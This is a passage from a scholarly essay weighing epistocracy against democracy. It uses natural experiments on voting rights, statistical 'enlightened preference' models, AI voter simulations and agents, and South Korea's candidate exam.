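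Brennan also objects, with some justification, when democrats compare an ideal democracy with a flawed epistocracy, and he asks them to look at how real voters behave. By the same standard, he should look at how real governments behave when they decide who may vote, and the record of literacy tests is the main evidence available. He partly accepts this, since he wants a trial in one state first. New York came fairly close to running one when it moved its literacy test from election officials to educators and kept statistics. Nobody there measured whether the state was better governed as a result, but economists have since studied what happened to public spending and turnout when literacy tests ended in other states.

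The record also suggests that a suffrage exam is hard to undo, because people who fail can't vote against it and those who pass have little reason to. New York rewrote its constitution in 1938 and amended the article on voting three times in the next thirteen years without changing the literacy requirement. Congress or the federal courts had to end the tests in Mississippi, Louisiana and New York. Plural voting, by contrast, left everyone who already had a vote with some power to oppose it. An ordinary parliamentary majority was enough to end it in Britain, while Belgium abolished it only after twenty-five years, two failed general strikes and a world war.

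## Natural experiments on who votes and who may stand

Economists have used natural experiments to study whether government improves when the electorate is better educated. A natural experiment is an event, such as a new law or an equipment shortage, that affects some people but not other, similar people, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Researchers cannot assign the right to vote at random, and simple comparisons are misleading because places with well-educated voters are usually also richer and would probably have better hospitals regardless of who voted.

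If ignorant voting makes policy worse, as step 2 of the epistocrats' argument claims, policy should get worse when many poorly educated people gain the vote and better when they lose it. Better-educated politicians should also govern better. Economists can use these events to test those predictions, with education as a proxy for competence because censuses record schooling and nobody records political judgement. The proxy is crude, since someone like Brennan's Sally, who sensibly follows her sister's advice, might have left school at fourteen.

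### Brazil's voting machines

Until the mid-1990s, Brazil's paper ballot was in effect an unintended literacy test. People voted for state legislators by writing a name or a five-digit number on a ballot that carried only written instructions. There could be many candidates to choose from, such as the 1,265 who ran for São Paulo's state legislature in 1998. In the 1991 census, 23% of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials discarded any ballot that was blank or matched no candidate, and in the average municipality about a third of the votes for the state legislature in 1994 did not count.

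The electoral authority then introduced a voting machine, mainly to speed up the count. The voter types a number on a keypad like a telephone's, sees the candidate's photograph, and either confirms the vote or starts again. If the number matches no candidate, the machine displays a message. Fewer votes went uncounted, which the machine's chief designer called "a surprise".

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, studied the 1998 election, when a shortage of these machines meant that only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Fujiwara found no significant differences in income, illiteracy or population between municipalities just above and just below that line, but the share of votes that counted jumped from about 78% to 90% at the line. Turnout did not change, and the share of votes that counted did not jump in 1994,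 when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. The gain was about 15 percentage points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 in the others, so the machines mostly helped less educated people.

To find out whether this changed policy, Fujiwara had to compare states, because the 1998 election chose state governments. Suppose that 80% of voters in one state live in large municipalities and so switch to machines in 1998, compared with 30% in another state. In 2002 the remaining 20% switch in the first state and the remaining 70% in the second. If the newly counted votes affect health spending, it should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. Spending did follow this pattern. Any other explanation would have to account for spending growing faster in the more urban states for four years and then more slowly after the next election,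 which is hard to imagine.

The table gives Fujiwara's estimates of what happened when a whole state moved from paper to machines.

| Outcome | Average | Effect in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes that counted | 82.9% | +10.2 | Yes |
| Share of state spending on health | 9.9% | +3.4 | Yes |
| Seven or more prenatal visits, mothers without primary schooling | 36.2% | +6.9 | Only with added controls |
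| Seven or more prenatal visits, other mothers | 56.9% | +3.1 | No |
| Low-weight births, mothers without primary schooling | 7.7% | −0.5 | Yes |
| Low-weight births, other mothers | 6.3% | +0.2 | No |

Health spending rose by about a third of its average over eight years. Spending by municipal governments, which held their elections in different years, did not follow the pattern, and neither did state income or poverty. Brazil has only 27 states, though, so the estimates for mothers and babies are much less certain than the estimate for votes.

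An epistocrat can accept all this and still deny that Brazil was better governed. Richer Brazilians often pay for private care, so a larger public health budget mainly benefits the poor. On this reading, politicians only moved money towards people whose votes had started to count. Total spending did not clearly change, and the extra money for health seems to have come from the "administration and planning" category. Fujiwara could not tell what that category had been paying for, and says that losses elsewhere may offset the gains in health. *Voting Technology, Franchise Extension, and the Political Budget Cycle* adds that health spending by Brazilian legislatures peaks as elections approach, which could mean politicians were courting voters with short memories.

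This is a fair objection to any claim that wider voting improved government overall. But step 2 predicts harm, and underweight births are one of the few outcomes that almost everyone would agree to count. They became rarer among the mothers whose votes had been most likely to go uncounted, with no sign of a significant increase among the rest.

The epistocrat's better reply is that the paper ballot tested the wrong thing. A woman who cannot write down a five-digit number may know which candidate will keep her clinic open, so the machines may have added competent voters rather than ignorant ones. That seems likely for many of them. This reply also supports Méndez's point that people with little schooling know things about policy that an educated electorate lacks. And it makes studies that rank voters by schooling less useful to both sides, since they don't measure how much the people who gained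 votes knew about politics.

### The end of literacy tests in the American South

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in seven of the eleven states of the former Confederacy. The other four (Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas) had no such tests. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration rose from 33.8% to 56.5% in the seven states and from 60% to 71.4% in the other four. NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary of research by the economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington, puts Black registration in Mississippi at less than 8% just before the Act.

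Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, examined whether state money went to the places that gained voters when literacy tests ended. Registrars had used the tests mainly against Black applicants, so ending them should have mattered most in counties with many Black residents. They compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations, before and after 1965, in states with and without tests. They call this a triple difference in the published version (2014). They needed the states without tests because the civil rights movement was bringing voters and money to Black communities across the South.

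In counties where a test had ended, each extra percentage point of Black population went with an extra 0.46% rise in turnout at presidential elections over twenty years, and an extra 0.43% rise in state grants per resident. For the average county in the seven states, where 29% of residents were Black, the second figure comes to 12.4% more state money. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives higher grant figures from a later version of the research, 0.57% per point and 16.4% in all. Nearly three quarters of these grants paid for schools, and the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same counties.

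The estimates are averages for residents, and the effect shrinks and is no longer statistically significant if every county counts equally. In the year-by-year estimates, the difference in grants is clear only in 1977. But the timing fits, and the pattern holds when Cascio and Washington allow for child poverty or restrict the comparison to more similar counties.

White politicians made most of these decisions. The South had no Black governors in this period and few Black legislators. George Wallace, who had promised Alabama permanent segregation in 1963, was courting Black voters within a decade. This clearly illustrates Kogelmann's argument that politicians must consider anyone who might vote next time.

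This may not count against a competence exam. If the tests had really measured education, turnout should have risen more in counties where fewer adults had finished high school. Cascio and Washington found that a county's racial make-up, rather than its schooling, predicted the change, so the barrier that ended in 1965 was mostly racial. Brennan's reply about tests given in bad faith therefore applies to this study too.

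The design also can't show whether any state was better governed as a whole, because it compares counties within the same state and removes changes in the state's total budget. A state that wasted twice as much money but shared its spending more evenly would produce the same result. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that Black political participation benefited the South as a whole. That claim is much closer to the one epistocrats dispute, but it needs different evidence.

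### The cost of losing the vote

Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, studied the opposite change, using the poll taxes and literacy tests that Southern states introduced at different dates between 1870 and 1910. Naidu compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border when one state restricted voting before the other. These counties usually had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes.

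Naidu found that poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered turnout by 8 to 22%. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23% in Black schools, with no significant change in white schools. Farmland value per acre rose by 3.5%, even though the Black population fell by 4%. Using these changes in an economic model, he estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income and that landowners gained 12%. Poor whites gained little. The income figures depend on the model's assumptions, while the figures for turnout and teachers come more directly from comparing counties.

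Formal laws were a secondary cause of exclusion. Jones and Walsh (2024) conclude that white southerners first used political manipulation and extra-legal means, and turned to poll taxes and literacy tests once the process was well under way. Black turnout fell more in the earlier stage. Naidu's estimates are therefore best read as the additional effect of the laws on people who were still managing to vote.

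Illiteracy was high among Black southerners, so disenfranchisement probably left a more literate electorate. Yet Black schools lost teachers, which should not have happened if a more educated electorate governs better for everyone. An epistocrat can again blame bad faith, but Naidu's result doesn't seem to depend on it. Legislators had less reason to fund the schools of people who could no longer vote, and the same would have been true if those people had lost the vote by failing a fair exam.

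An epistocrat could reasonably reply that this objection depends on the size of the excluded group. A rule that removed 2% of voters, scattered across every town and class, would give politicians no obvious group to neglect. In the South, politicians could direct money to counties by race, and in Brazil the voters who gained shared a need for public clinics. But an exam that excluded so few people would do little to improve policy. Plural voting is perhaps a better answer, since politicians would still have a reason to seek the support of people with one vote.

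### Do educated leaders govern better?

In an earlier draft of his Brazilian study, Fujiwara (2010) found that the machines also increased the number of state legislators with little education. This did not prevent health outcomes from improving for poorer families. We can't credit the new legislators with the improvement, because sitting legislators may have changed their behaviour to win the new votes.

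The best evidence that education matters in a leader comes from deaths in office. Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, so ordinary changes of leader reveal little about a leader's effect on growth. Natural deaths do not usually depend on the growth rate. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) collected data on more than 1,000 political leaders between 1875 and 2004 and looked at those who left office through natural death or terminal illness. Annual growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the loss of a leader with a postgraduate qualification and by 0.05 points after the loss of any other, according to figures quoted from the article in a blog post, *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011). Over five years, 0.713 points a year would amount to roughly 3.5% of national income, which is a very large effect for one person's education.

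The weakness is that the timing of a leader's death is more or less random, but whether the leader had a degree is not. The timing can show that a particular leader mattered, but not that the doctorate was the reason. The reason could instead be the ability, family connections or political conditions that had brought a person with a doctorate to power. This may not be a serious problem for an epistocrat, since an exam only has to pick out good leaders, not make them good. But if conditions in the country explain the difference, requiring degrees elsewhere would achieve nothing.

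By contrast, Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu (2016), in *What Good Is a College Degree?*, found that leaders with college degrees did about as well as leaders without them, or worse. They studied national leaders, members of the United States Congress and Brazilian mayors. The college-educated leaders did not preside over greater prosperity, pass more bills or do better with voters, and Brazilian audits found them no less corrupt.

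The studies may disagree partly because they divide politicians at different levels of education. Besley and colleagues compare leaders who have postgraduate qualifications with everyone else, while Carnes and Lupu compare college graduates with non-graduates. Both findings could be right if we can infer little about a politician from an ordinary degree but more from a doctorate. The studies also cover different offices, and a head of government can affect the national growth rate in a way that a mayor can't.

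Selection probably matters more. If voters and parties prefer graduates, other things being equal, someone without a degree needs another strength to win, such as experience running a union or a business. Graduates and non-graduates in office might then perform equally well even if education did help, because the election had already removed the weaker non-graduates. The epistocrat can use this to argue that Carnes and Lupu underestimate the value of education. But it helps the democrat more, because if elections already do this screening, a degree requirement would mainly remove the non-graduates who had impressed voters in some other way.

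Democracies seem to favour educated leaders even without a rule requiring it. In *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, Besley and Reynal-Querol studied over 1,400 world leaders between 1848 and 2004 and found that democracies were about 20% more likely than autocracies to select highly educated ones. This fits Landa and Pevnick's view that voters with equal votes can give power to people they consider capable. An epistocrat who relies on the growth results therefore has to explain why the same evidence isn't a reason to prefer elections.

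The subject a leader studied may be more informative than their level of education. *Leaders' Education and Economic Liberalization* (Li, Xi and Yao, 2018) uses data from over 140 countries and finds that educated leaders did more to liberalise their economies, especially if they had studied economics or natural science. This is probably the most useful result for someone designing an exam, because it suggests that particular knowledge affects particular decisions. But people disagree about when liberalisation is good policy, and critics who doubt that examiners can be neutral would expect leaders who studied economics to be more likely to do what many economists recommend.

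### What happens when the law requires schooling

A schooling rule for candidates can have an effect only where voters would otherwise have elected someone without the schooling. Some of those people would have won narrowly and others by a landslide. Studies of close elections cover only the narrow winners, but the rule would also exclude the popular local leader who left school early and wins easily every time. So a legislature could not use even a reliable finding that graduates govern better on average to predict the effects of banning everyone else.

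Pakistan introduced a rule of this kind in 2002, when its military government required candidates for parliament to have a bachelor's degree. The economist Madiha Afzal studied it in *Do Barriers to Candidacy Reduce Political Competition?* (2014). The rule disqualified 60 of 207 incumbent legislators, so Afzal could compare the constituencies that lost their member with those that did not. She measured electoral competition, not the quality of the laws or services that followed. The rule also gave politicians a strong reason to get a certificate by any means, and investigators later found that dozens of legislators had fake degrees. Kogelmann predicted the same problem for volunteering.

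The Indian states of Rajasthan and Haryana introduced minimum schooling rules for village council candidates in 2014 and 2015, in districts where many older women had never been to school. The Indian evidence on how educated politicians perform is mostly about state legislators, who face no such rule. Rahul Lahoti and Soham Sahoo (2020), in *Are Educated Leaders Good for Education?*, used close elections to compare constituencies with more and less educated legislators. They found that an educated legislator did not, on average, improve schooling, even though education is the policy area where one would most expect a legislator's own schooling to help.

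A defender of epistocracy can fairly say that none of these studies tests a well-made exam. A degree reflects what someone could afford at twenty, and a village school certificate shows even less about political judgement. An AI assessor that examined candidates on budgets, evidence and the law might predict performance much better. The natural experiments give no reason to rule that out, but they provide no evidence for it.

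They do suggest how to find out. Brennan's trial in New Hampshire would be hard to interpret, because a single state changes every year for reasons unconnected with its voting rules. A state could learn more by copying Brazil's accidental experiment and introducing the exam for local elections only in towns above a certain size, then extending it to the others four years later. Someone would need to choose the measures of success before anyone knew which towns had done better. Agreeing on them might be the hardest part, since people who fail the exam may want different things from their town than people who pass, and only those who pass would elect the officials who choose the measures.

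## Statistical models of what an informed public would choose

Enlightened preference voting keeps the same electorate but changes how the state counts the votes, whereas literacy tests, voting machines and degree requirements all changed who could vote or stand for office. A statistician uses voters' quiz scores and details such as age, income, race and region to estimate how the same people would have voted if they had known all the answers, and the estimate decides the election. Brennan (2016), who also calls the system a "simulated oracle", would ask citizens which policies they support as well as which candidates.

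Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) gives the fullest defence in *The case for modelled democracy*. He thinks Brennan is wrong to call the system a form of epistocracy, because nobody loses the vote. Whether Ahlstrom-Vij is right depends on how the model treats the votes of people who do badly on the quiz.

### How the estimate works

The model compares people who have similar backgrounds but know different amounts about politics. If well-informed nurses in their forties support a policy more than other nurses of that age, the model treats the difference as an effect of knowledge and predicts that the others would support it more if they knew more. This avoids dropping uninformed people from the poll, which would make the sample unrepresentative.

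For a yes-or-no question, the regression is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bK + cD + d(K × D)

where p is the probability that a person supports the measure, K is her quiz score on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is her demographic details. The number b gives the effect of knowledge and c the effect of background. The last term is the interaction, which allows knowledge to matter more in some groups than in others, or to push them in opposite directions. The statistician estimates a, b, c and d from people's real answers. She then sets everyone's K to 1, leaves D unchanged, calculates a new p for each person and takes the average.

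In this invented example there are two groups, and people are either informed or uninformed.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the public | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Share who are informed | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| Support among the uninformed | 30% | 60% | 39% |
| Support among the informed | 50% | 70% | 61% |
| Actual support | 35% | 65% | 47% |
| Simulated support | 50% | 70% | 58% |

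If K is 1 for informed people and D is 1 for group 2, the regression gives a = −0.85, b = 0.85, c = 1.25 and d = −0.41. The negative d means that knowledge makes less difference in group 2. The measure loses an ordinary vote with 47% but wins with 58% under the model. A suffrage exam that admitted only informed people would give it 61%, because group 2 would make up 57% of the voters. The model keeps group 2 at its true share of 40%, which largely answers the demographic objection for any group that the statistician records.

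But the votes of the uninformed don't affect the 58%, which is the average of 50% and 70%, weighted by the size of the groups. If they had all voted the other way, simulated support would still be 58%. They count only toward the size of their demographic groups. The result is the same as if the state had barred them from voting and reweighted everyone else by group, so Brennan seems right to call this epistocracy.

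Graded quiz scores can even give some people negative votes. Suppose equal numbers of people score 0, 1 and 2 on a two-question quiz, and a statistician fits the best straight line to their levels of support and uses its value at 2 as the estimate for a fully informed public. Compared with an ordinary election, each person who scored 2 then has two and a half votes, each person who scored 1 has one, and each person who scored 0 has minus half a vote. When more low scorers vote for a measure, support appears to rise less with knowledge, so the estimate falls. The curve in the regression above can behave in the same way. Treating each score as a separate category would prevent this, but low scorers' votes would again count for nothing.

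### What the models have found

The method comes largely from Althaus, who applied it in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998) to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He found that polls could make the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would be if everyone were equally well informed.

His later book covers more questions. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that public opinion shifted by an average of 6.5 percentage points, less than the 12.8-point average for individuals, because many individual changes cancelled out. The simulated public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. It was also more dovish in foreign policy, though more willing to be involved abroad. These mixed results make it harder to dismiss the method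 as a way of helping one party. The shifts were largest among groups that tend to know less about politics, such as poor people, rural people and those who had not finished high school.

Caplan used a similar method for beliefs about economics, with economic training instead of a quiz as the measure of knowledge. He estimated that if Americans had an economist's education but kept their own incomes, jobs and party loyalties, they would agree with economists much more. For example, they would worry less about foreign trade and immigration. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Caplan wants to limit what governments do, so that voters' ignorance matters less. He does not conclude that the state should act on such estimates.

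Informed voting would change the outcomes of elections less often than it would change opinions on particular policies. Larry Bartels simulated six American presidential elections and found that full information would have lowered the Democratic vote by almost two points and the incumbent vote by almost five, but would not have changed any of the winners. Similar studies found that the outcome would probably have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. In Denmark, doubling voters' knowledge would have almost doubled the Conservative vote in one election, but the same coalition would have governed. Ahlstrom-Vij expects larger effects over time because parties would start to compete for simulated votes. That is plausible, but data from ordinary elections can't show how large the effects would be.

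He also tried the method on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Of the 2,194 people in a survey from the following year, 1,467 gave all the information he needed. His model raised support for Remain from 49.4% to 54.5%, which would have reversed the result if the people surveyed had been the whole electorate. The model in his appendix seems to have no interaction terms, so it assumes that knowledge pushes everyone in the same direction.

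### Does knowledge cause the difference?

A regression can show that informed people vote differently from similar people who know less, but it can't show that knowledge causes the difference, because people don't acquire political knowledge at random. Someone whose family argued about politics at dinner may know more and also have different values, and the regression can't adjust for that upbringing because the survey won't have recorded it.

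In the invented example, suppose that upbringing explains the whole gap in support between informed and uninformed people. Informing everyone would then leave support at 47%, but the model's estimate would still be 58%. If knowledge explains part of the gap, informing everyone would raise support by that fraction of 11 points. The measure needs just over 3 more points to win, so the model's predicted winner is right if knowledge explains more than about 27% of the gap. A badly biased estimate can therefore still give the right result, but nobody can tell from the survey how much of the gap knowledge explains.

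This is a version of Estlund's worry about hidden differences between educated people and everyone else. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if critics can name a missing trait, statisticians can add it to the model. If they can't, he argues, they are demanding a certainty that no electoral system provides, since low turnout, faulty machines and gerrymandering can all keep results from reflecting the popular will.

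The second half of this reply is a fair answer to a critic who says only that bias is possible. But people differ in how interested they are in politics, and it would be surprising if that affected only their quiz scores. Adding traits to the model isn't straightforward either. When Ahlstrom-Vij added a measure of authoritarian attitudes to his referendum model, simulated support for Remain fell to 51.9%. When he instead removed party identity and union membership, it rose to 55.7%. He prefers to leave authoritarianism out, because learning about politics may prevent an authoritarian disposition from developing, and controlling for the disposition would hide that effect. But it may also be true that authoritarian people learn less about politics and would have voted Leave anyway, in which case leaving the trait out exaggerates the effect of knowledge.

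Remain wins in all three models, but its margin ranges from 4 to 11 points. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of all reasonable models, so someone would have to decide which models are reasonable. In a close election, that decision could determine the result.

Experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose at random who receives information. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined surveys with such experiments and found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the budget goes to foreign aid, change many Americans' political views. LSE (2014) describes another experiment, in which researchers told people where the parties stood. Those who had known least changed their attitudes most, and those who were already fully informed did not change theirs.

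These experiments support the claim that ignorance affects opinion, but they don't validate any particular model. In the second, information moved people towards the Democrats, whereas Bartels's simulations suggest that Democrats would lose votes if everyone were fully informed. Both results could be right, since learning the parties' positions differs from a lifetime of following politics. But a government that had to act on one of them would need to know which kind of information matters.

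### What counts as fully informed

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the consequences of each choice. *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus 2003) quotes her definition to illustrate the idea behind enlightened preferences. In practice, researchers measure knowledge with a few survey questions. Ahlstrom-Vij began with six and dropped two because they were too easy, so his model counted people as fully informed if they answered the other four correctly.

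He defends such short quizzes by arguing that political knowledge is general, so someone who can name several foreign leaders probably knows a lot else about politics. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found that scores on as few as five questions correlated with interviewers' ratings of how informed people were and with how much those people participated in politics. The choice of questions also made little difference to the scores.

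This is a good defence of the quiz as a measure of general knowledge, but Gilens found that general knowledge does not capture the effect of facts about particular policies. Those facts had the greatest effect on people who knew the most about politics in general. A simulated voter with a perfect quiz score may therefore still believe that crime is rising when it is falling. For a referendum on prison sentences, a question about the crime rate would be better than one about the Speaker of the House, but whoever chose which facts to ask about could affect the result.

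Quizzes also omit what people learn from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry or to face racism. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the model holds income and race constant, so it estimates what people would think if they kept that experience and gained the technical knowledge. This addresses Méndez's Information Gap Problem better than a suffrage exam can. The approach works less well for groups with few informed members, because the model then relies on a handful of unusual people or on a pattern from other groups.

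### Informed partisans

Some critics, including Hannon (2022) in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, think that well-informed citizens tend to be biased partisans. If so, a model that raises everyone's knowledge to the maximum may also simulate a more partisan country.

*Is Epistocracy Irrational?* summarises Hannon's evidence about how people vote. Less-informed American voters are more likely than others to reward a president for a strong economy, and they respond more when candidates change their ideological position. Better-informed voters tend to ignore these things, although voters are supposed to consider them. Gibbons answers that voters who reward a president for the economy often look only at recent months, so responding to the economy isn't always wise.

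Gibbons's main reply, that partisanship probably causes both the knowledge and the bias, is more useful for designing an exam than for building a model. If partisans study politics because they are partisan, then teaching facts to an easy-going voter would not make her partisan, but the model would still use the votes of informed partisans to predict how she would vote if informed. Controlling for how strongly people identify with a party would reduce this error. Testing how people reason, as Gibbons suggests, would probably reduce it further.

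Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that a more informed public would be more polarised but doesn't see this as a defect. Drawing on the political scientist John Zaller, he argues that informed citizens are better at identifying politicians and commentators who share their values, and adopt those people's positions. On this view, a simulated public would disagree more sharply because its members had worked out what their values imply. That may be true of disagreements about who deserves what, but it doesn't explain why informed partisans are also more critical of evidence they dislike, which is the part of Hannon's case that should trouble an epistocrat most.

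### What language models could add

Language models could first improve the questions. An AI interviewer could ask each voter about the facts relevant to her ballot, follow up on vague answers and record her reasons. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* includes a chapter on this kind of adaptive questioning and on using AI to help people delegate their votes to others with similar views.

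Researchers have used language models to predict what people would say about proposals they have not seen. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews several such projects. In one of them, *Generative Social Choice*, people described their views on abortion policy in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote new statements and predicted who would agree with them. 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is impressive, though people may rate a well-written statement generously when it is only roughly right.

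Predicting particular choices has proved harder. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' choices among policy proposals from the 2022 presidential election. The models correctly predicted 69% to 76% of choices they had not seen, compared with about 50% for guessing. They were more accurate for liberal and college-educated people. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (2025), von der Heyde and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, the characteristics of people in a German election survey and asked it how each had voted in 2017. It overestimated support for the Greens and the Left. It did reasonably well with typical groups, such as loyal partisans, but missed the mix of reasons behind other voters' choices.

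Current models are far more capable and can work from much better information. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. Its answers to a standard social survey matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched themselves two weeks later. Its accuracy also differed less between racial and ideological groups than in simulations based only on demographic details. This suggests that some of the failures came from stereotyping people by age, race and education, which is more or less what a demographic regression does.

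In an election, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. If AI systems misreport a quarter of all votes but the mistakes favour each side equally often, most of them cancel out. But if people without a degree make up 40% of the electorate, and the systems misreport just one in ten of their votes, always in the same direction, one side gains four percentage points.

Each of these tests compares a prediction with something a person said or did. A predicted enlightened preference can't be checked this way, because the informed version of the voter doesn't exist. A model that predicts today's opinions almost perfectly may still be wrong about how information would change them. The best available check is to teach a random sample of citizens about the issues for several months and see whether they vote as the model predicted. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that the few days of a deliberative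 poll would be enough, because people need longer to learn how to interpret political information. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends the enfranchisement lottery against epistocrats who would prefer an exam or a simulated oracle. One advantage of his lottery is that its voters have actually been taught about the issues and can explain what changed their minds.

### An agent for every citizen

The next step would be to let the simulation vote. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent trained on her opinions, moral intuitions and views on public spending. The agents would read every bill and vote on it, which no human electorate could do. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on any issue they cared about.

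An agent that votes as its owner would vote today is a tool for direct democracy. But Lavi also compares the agent to a lawyer who applies expert knowledge on a client's behalf. Such an agent would vote as its owner would if she understood the bill, estimating her enlightened preference from her own reasons instead of from the votes of informed strangers. No one would have to pass an exam, and owners could overrule their agents. This makes personal agents AI's most direct route to an epistocracy that excludes no one, though the system becomes less epistocratic the more freely citizens can overrule their agents.

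Lavi recognises that someone could manipulate the agents, or the media they learn from, on a very large scale. She suggests constitutional limits on what the agents may decide, and letting citizens choose their agents' sources. Her answer on privacy is weaker. She points out that banks and armies protect digital secrets, and that many people now share their political views online. But the secret ballot also protects people who keep their views from an employer or a violent husband, and an agent would store a detailed record of those views. Politicians would also have to build a system that takes away their own power, and Lavi has no real answer to this problem beyond saying that it is worth trying.

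Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions altogether, partly because people with conflicting interests need a procedure they can all see is fair. Paper ballots are slow and crude, but the losing party's supporters can watch volunteers count them. They could not check how a model with billions of parameters turned a conversation into a vote. An update from the model's supplier might also change millions of votes overnight.

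### Whether voters would accept it

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that an informed preference is a person's real preference. In his example, a man backs a policy to reduce immigration because he thinks it will help the economy. He then learns that immigration usually helps the economy, and regrets his choice. Ahlstrom-Vij infers that the man never really preferred the policy, since he would otherwise have nothing to regret except that a bad policy had gained a supporter.

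The argument is persuasive when a voter has made a factual mistake about how to get what he wants. But the regression only shows what informed people with his background chose, and he may care less about the economy than they do. A personal agent would do better, since it could ask him what he wants. It could also give him the facts and let him vote again, so nobody would need to simulate his answer.

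Ahlstrom-Vij also expects people to accept the results of modelled democracy because they would feel heard. Tom Tyler's research suggests that people comply with decisions they dislike if someone has listened to them, and modelled democracy would replace the ballot paper with a long interview about each voter's views. This seems optimistic, because losing under the model would be harder to accept than losing an ordinary election, where a voter on the losing side knows that more people disagreed with her than agreed. Under the model, her side might win 53% of the votes and still lose, and the official explanation would be that many of its supporters did not know what they wanted. She might also learn that her low quiz score had made her own vote count against her side.

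Officials could avoid most of these objections by publishing the estimate a few weeks before an election, without changing how votes are counted. Voters could then see where informed people with backgrounds like theirs disagreed with them, and ask what those people knew. Anyone who thought the model was wrong could ignore the estimate.

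## Case reports of tests and AI ratings for candidates

Neither an official estimate that voters may ignore nor a published rating of the candidates limits whom people can elect. A compulsory test for candidates does, even though everyone keeps an equal vote. If 55% of a town want a particular shopkeeper as mayor but she fails the exam, they can't elect her.

Such a test is epistocratic in a weaker sense than a suffrage exam, because it restricts who may hold office rather than who may choose the officeholders. Landa and Pevnick point out that few people object to competence tests for airline pilots, even though those who pass might share some hidden flaw, and that Plato compared governing to navigating a boat. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because passengers on a plane have already agreed where they are going, while voters choose a politician partly for the goals that politician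 would pursue.

James Madison and Thomas Jefferson defended elections partly as a way to pick out able people. Landa and Pevnick distinguish two ways elections might improve government. Elections may put better people into office, and the hope of re-election may make officeholders behave better. An entrance exam can help only with the first. Landa and Pevnick doubt that it could select for virtue, for much the same reason that Kogelmann doubts an exam could detect a voter's motives. Officeholders also face temptations that applicants don't, so someone who is honest when applying may not stay honest in office.

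Compulsory exams for candidates could also threaten public order. Under weighted voting, a candidate could lose even though everyone knew that most citizens had voted for her, and her supporters might then try to put her in office by other means. A popular politician who failed a compulsory exam would be in a similar position, except that there would be no vote count to show how much support he had.

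The effect of a test depends largely on who imposes it. If the law requires candidates to pass, a person who fails can't stand at all. If a party requires it, she loses that party's nomination but can often stand for another party or as an independent. If someone only publishes her score, she stays on the ballot and voters decide how much weight to give it. Where one party always wins, though, its nomination rule has almost the same effect as a legal bar.

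### South Korea's aptitude test

Lee Jun-seok was 36 when he became leader of the People Power Party, South Korea's main conservative party, in June 2021. He had promised to make the party's candidates take an exam. In *Young leader's nomination exam plan raises question*, Jung describes a plan to test reading comprehension, presentation and computer skills, including Excel. Everyone seeking a nomination for the 2022 local elections would have to take the exam, even the sitting mayors of Seoul and Busan. Candidates could retake it, and Lee Jun-seok said he only wanted to check that they met a minimum standard, not to grade them.

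The exam that the party held on 17 April 2022 was quite different and no longer covered spreadsheets. Yoon reports in *Allegations of 'Candidate Selection by Grades' and 'Making Money from Workbooks' Arise* that about 4,500 people aged 20 to 81 took it. It had 30 multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering the party's own rules, election law, North Korea, foreign affairs and security, public safety, youth policy, local autonomy, data interpretation and situational judgment. Asia Economy's *Controversy Sparked by the 'Gongjik Huboja Gicho Jagyeok Pyeongga' Abolition Proposal* notes that the test applied only to people seeking seats on metropolitan, provincial and local councils. Candidates for mayor no longer had to take it, and those for governor, the National Assembly and the presidency were also exempt.

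These exemptions are hard to defend on epistocratic grounds. Brennan's competence principle concerns high-stakes decisions, and the mayor of Seoul makes more of those than a district councillor. The exemptions may exist because a party leader finds it easier to test newcomers than powerful colleagues.

For candidates on the party's lists for proportional seats, the exam had a pass mark: 70 out of 100 for a metropolitan or provincial council and 60 for a local one. Candidates in ordinary constituencies had no pass mark but received a bonus of up to 10% in proportion to their score, so 85 points brought 8.5%. Neither rule was very demanding. If all questions carried equal marks, someone who knew 14 answers and guessed the other 16 would reach 60 on average. And if the bonus multiplied each candidate's support in a two-way contest for a nomination, a candidate with 85 points would beat a rival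 with 60 points if her share of the support was above

1.06 / (1.085 + 1.06) = 49.4%

A lead of 25 points in the exam would then be worth a little over half a percentage point of support.

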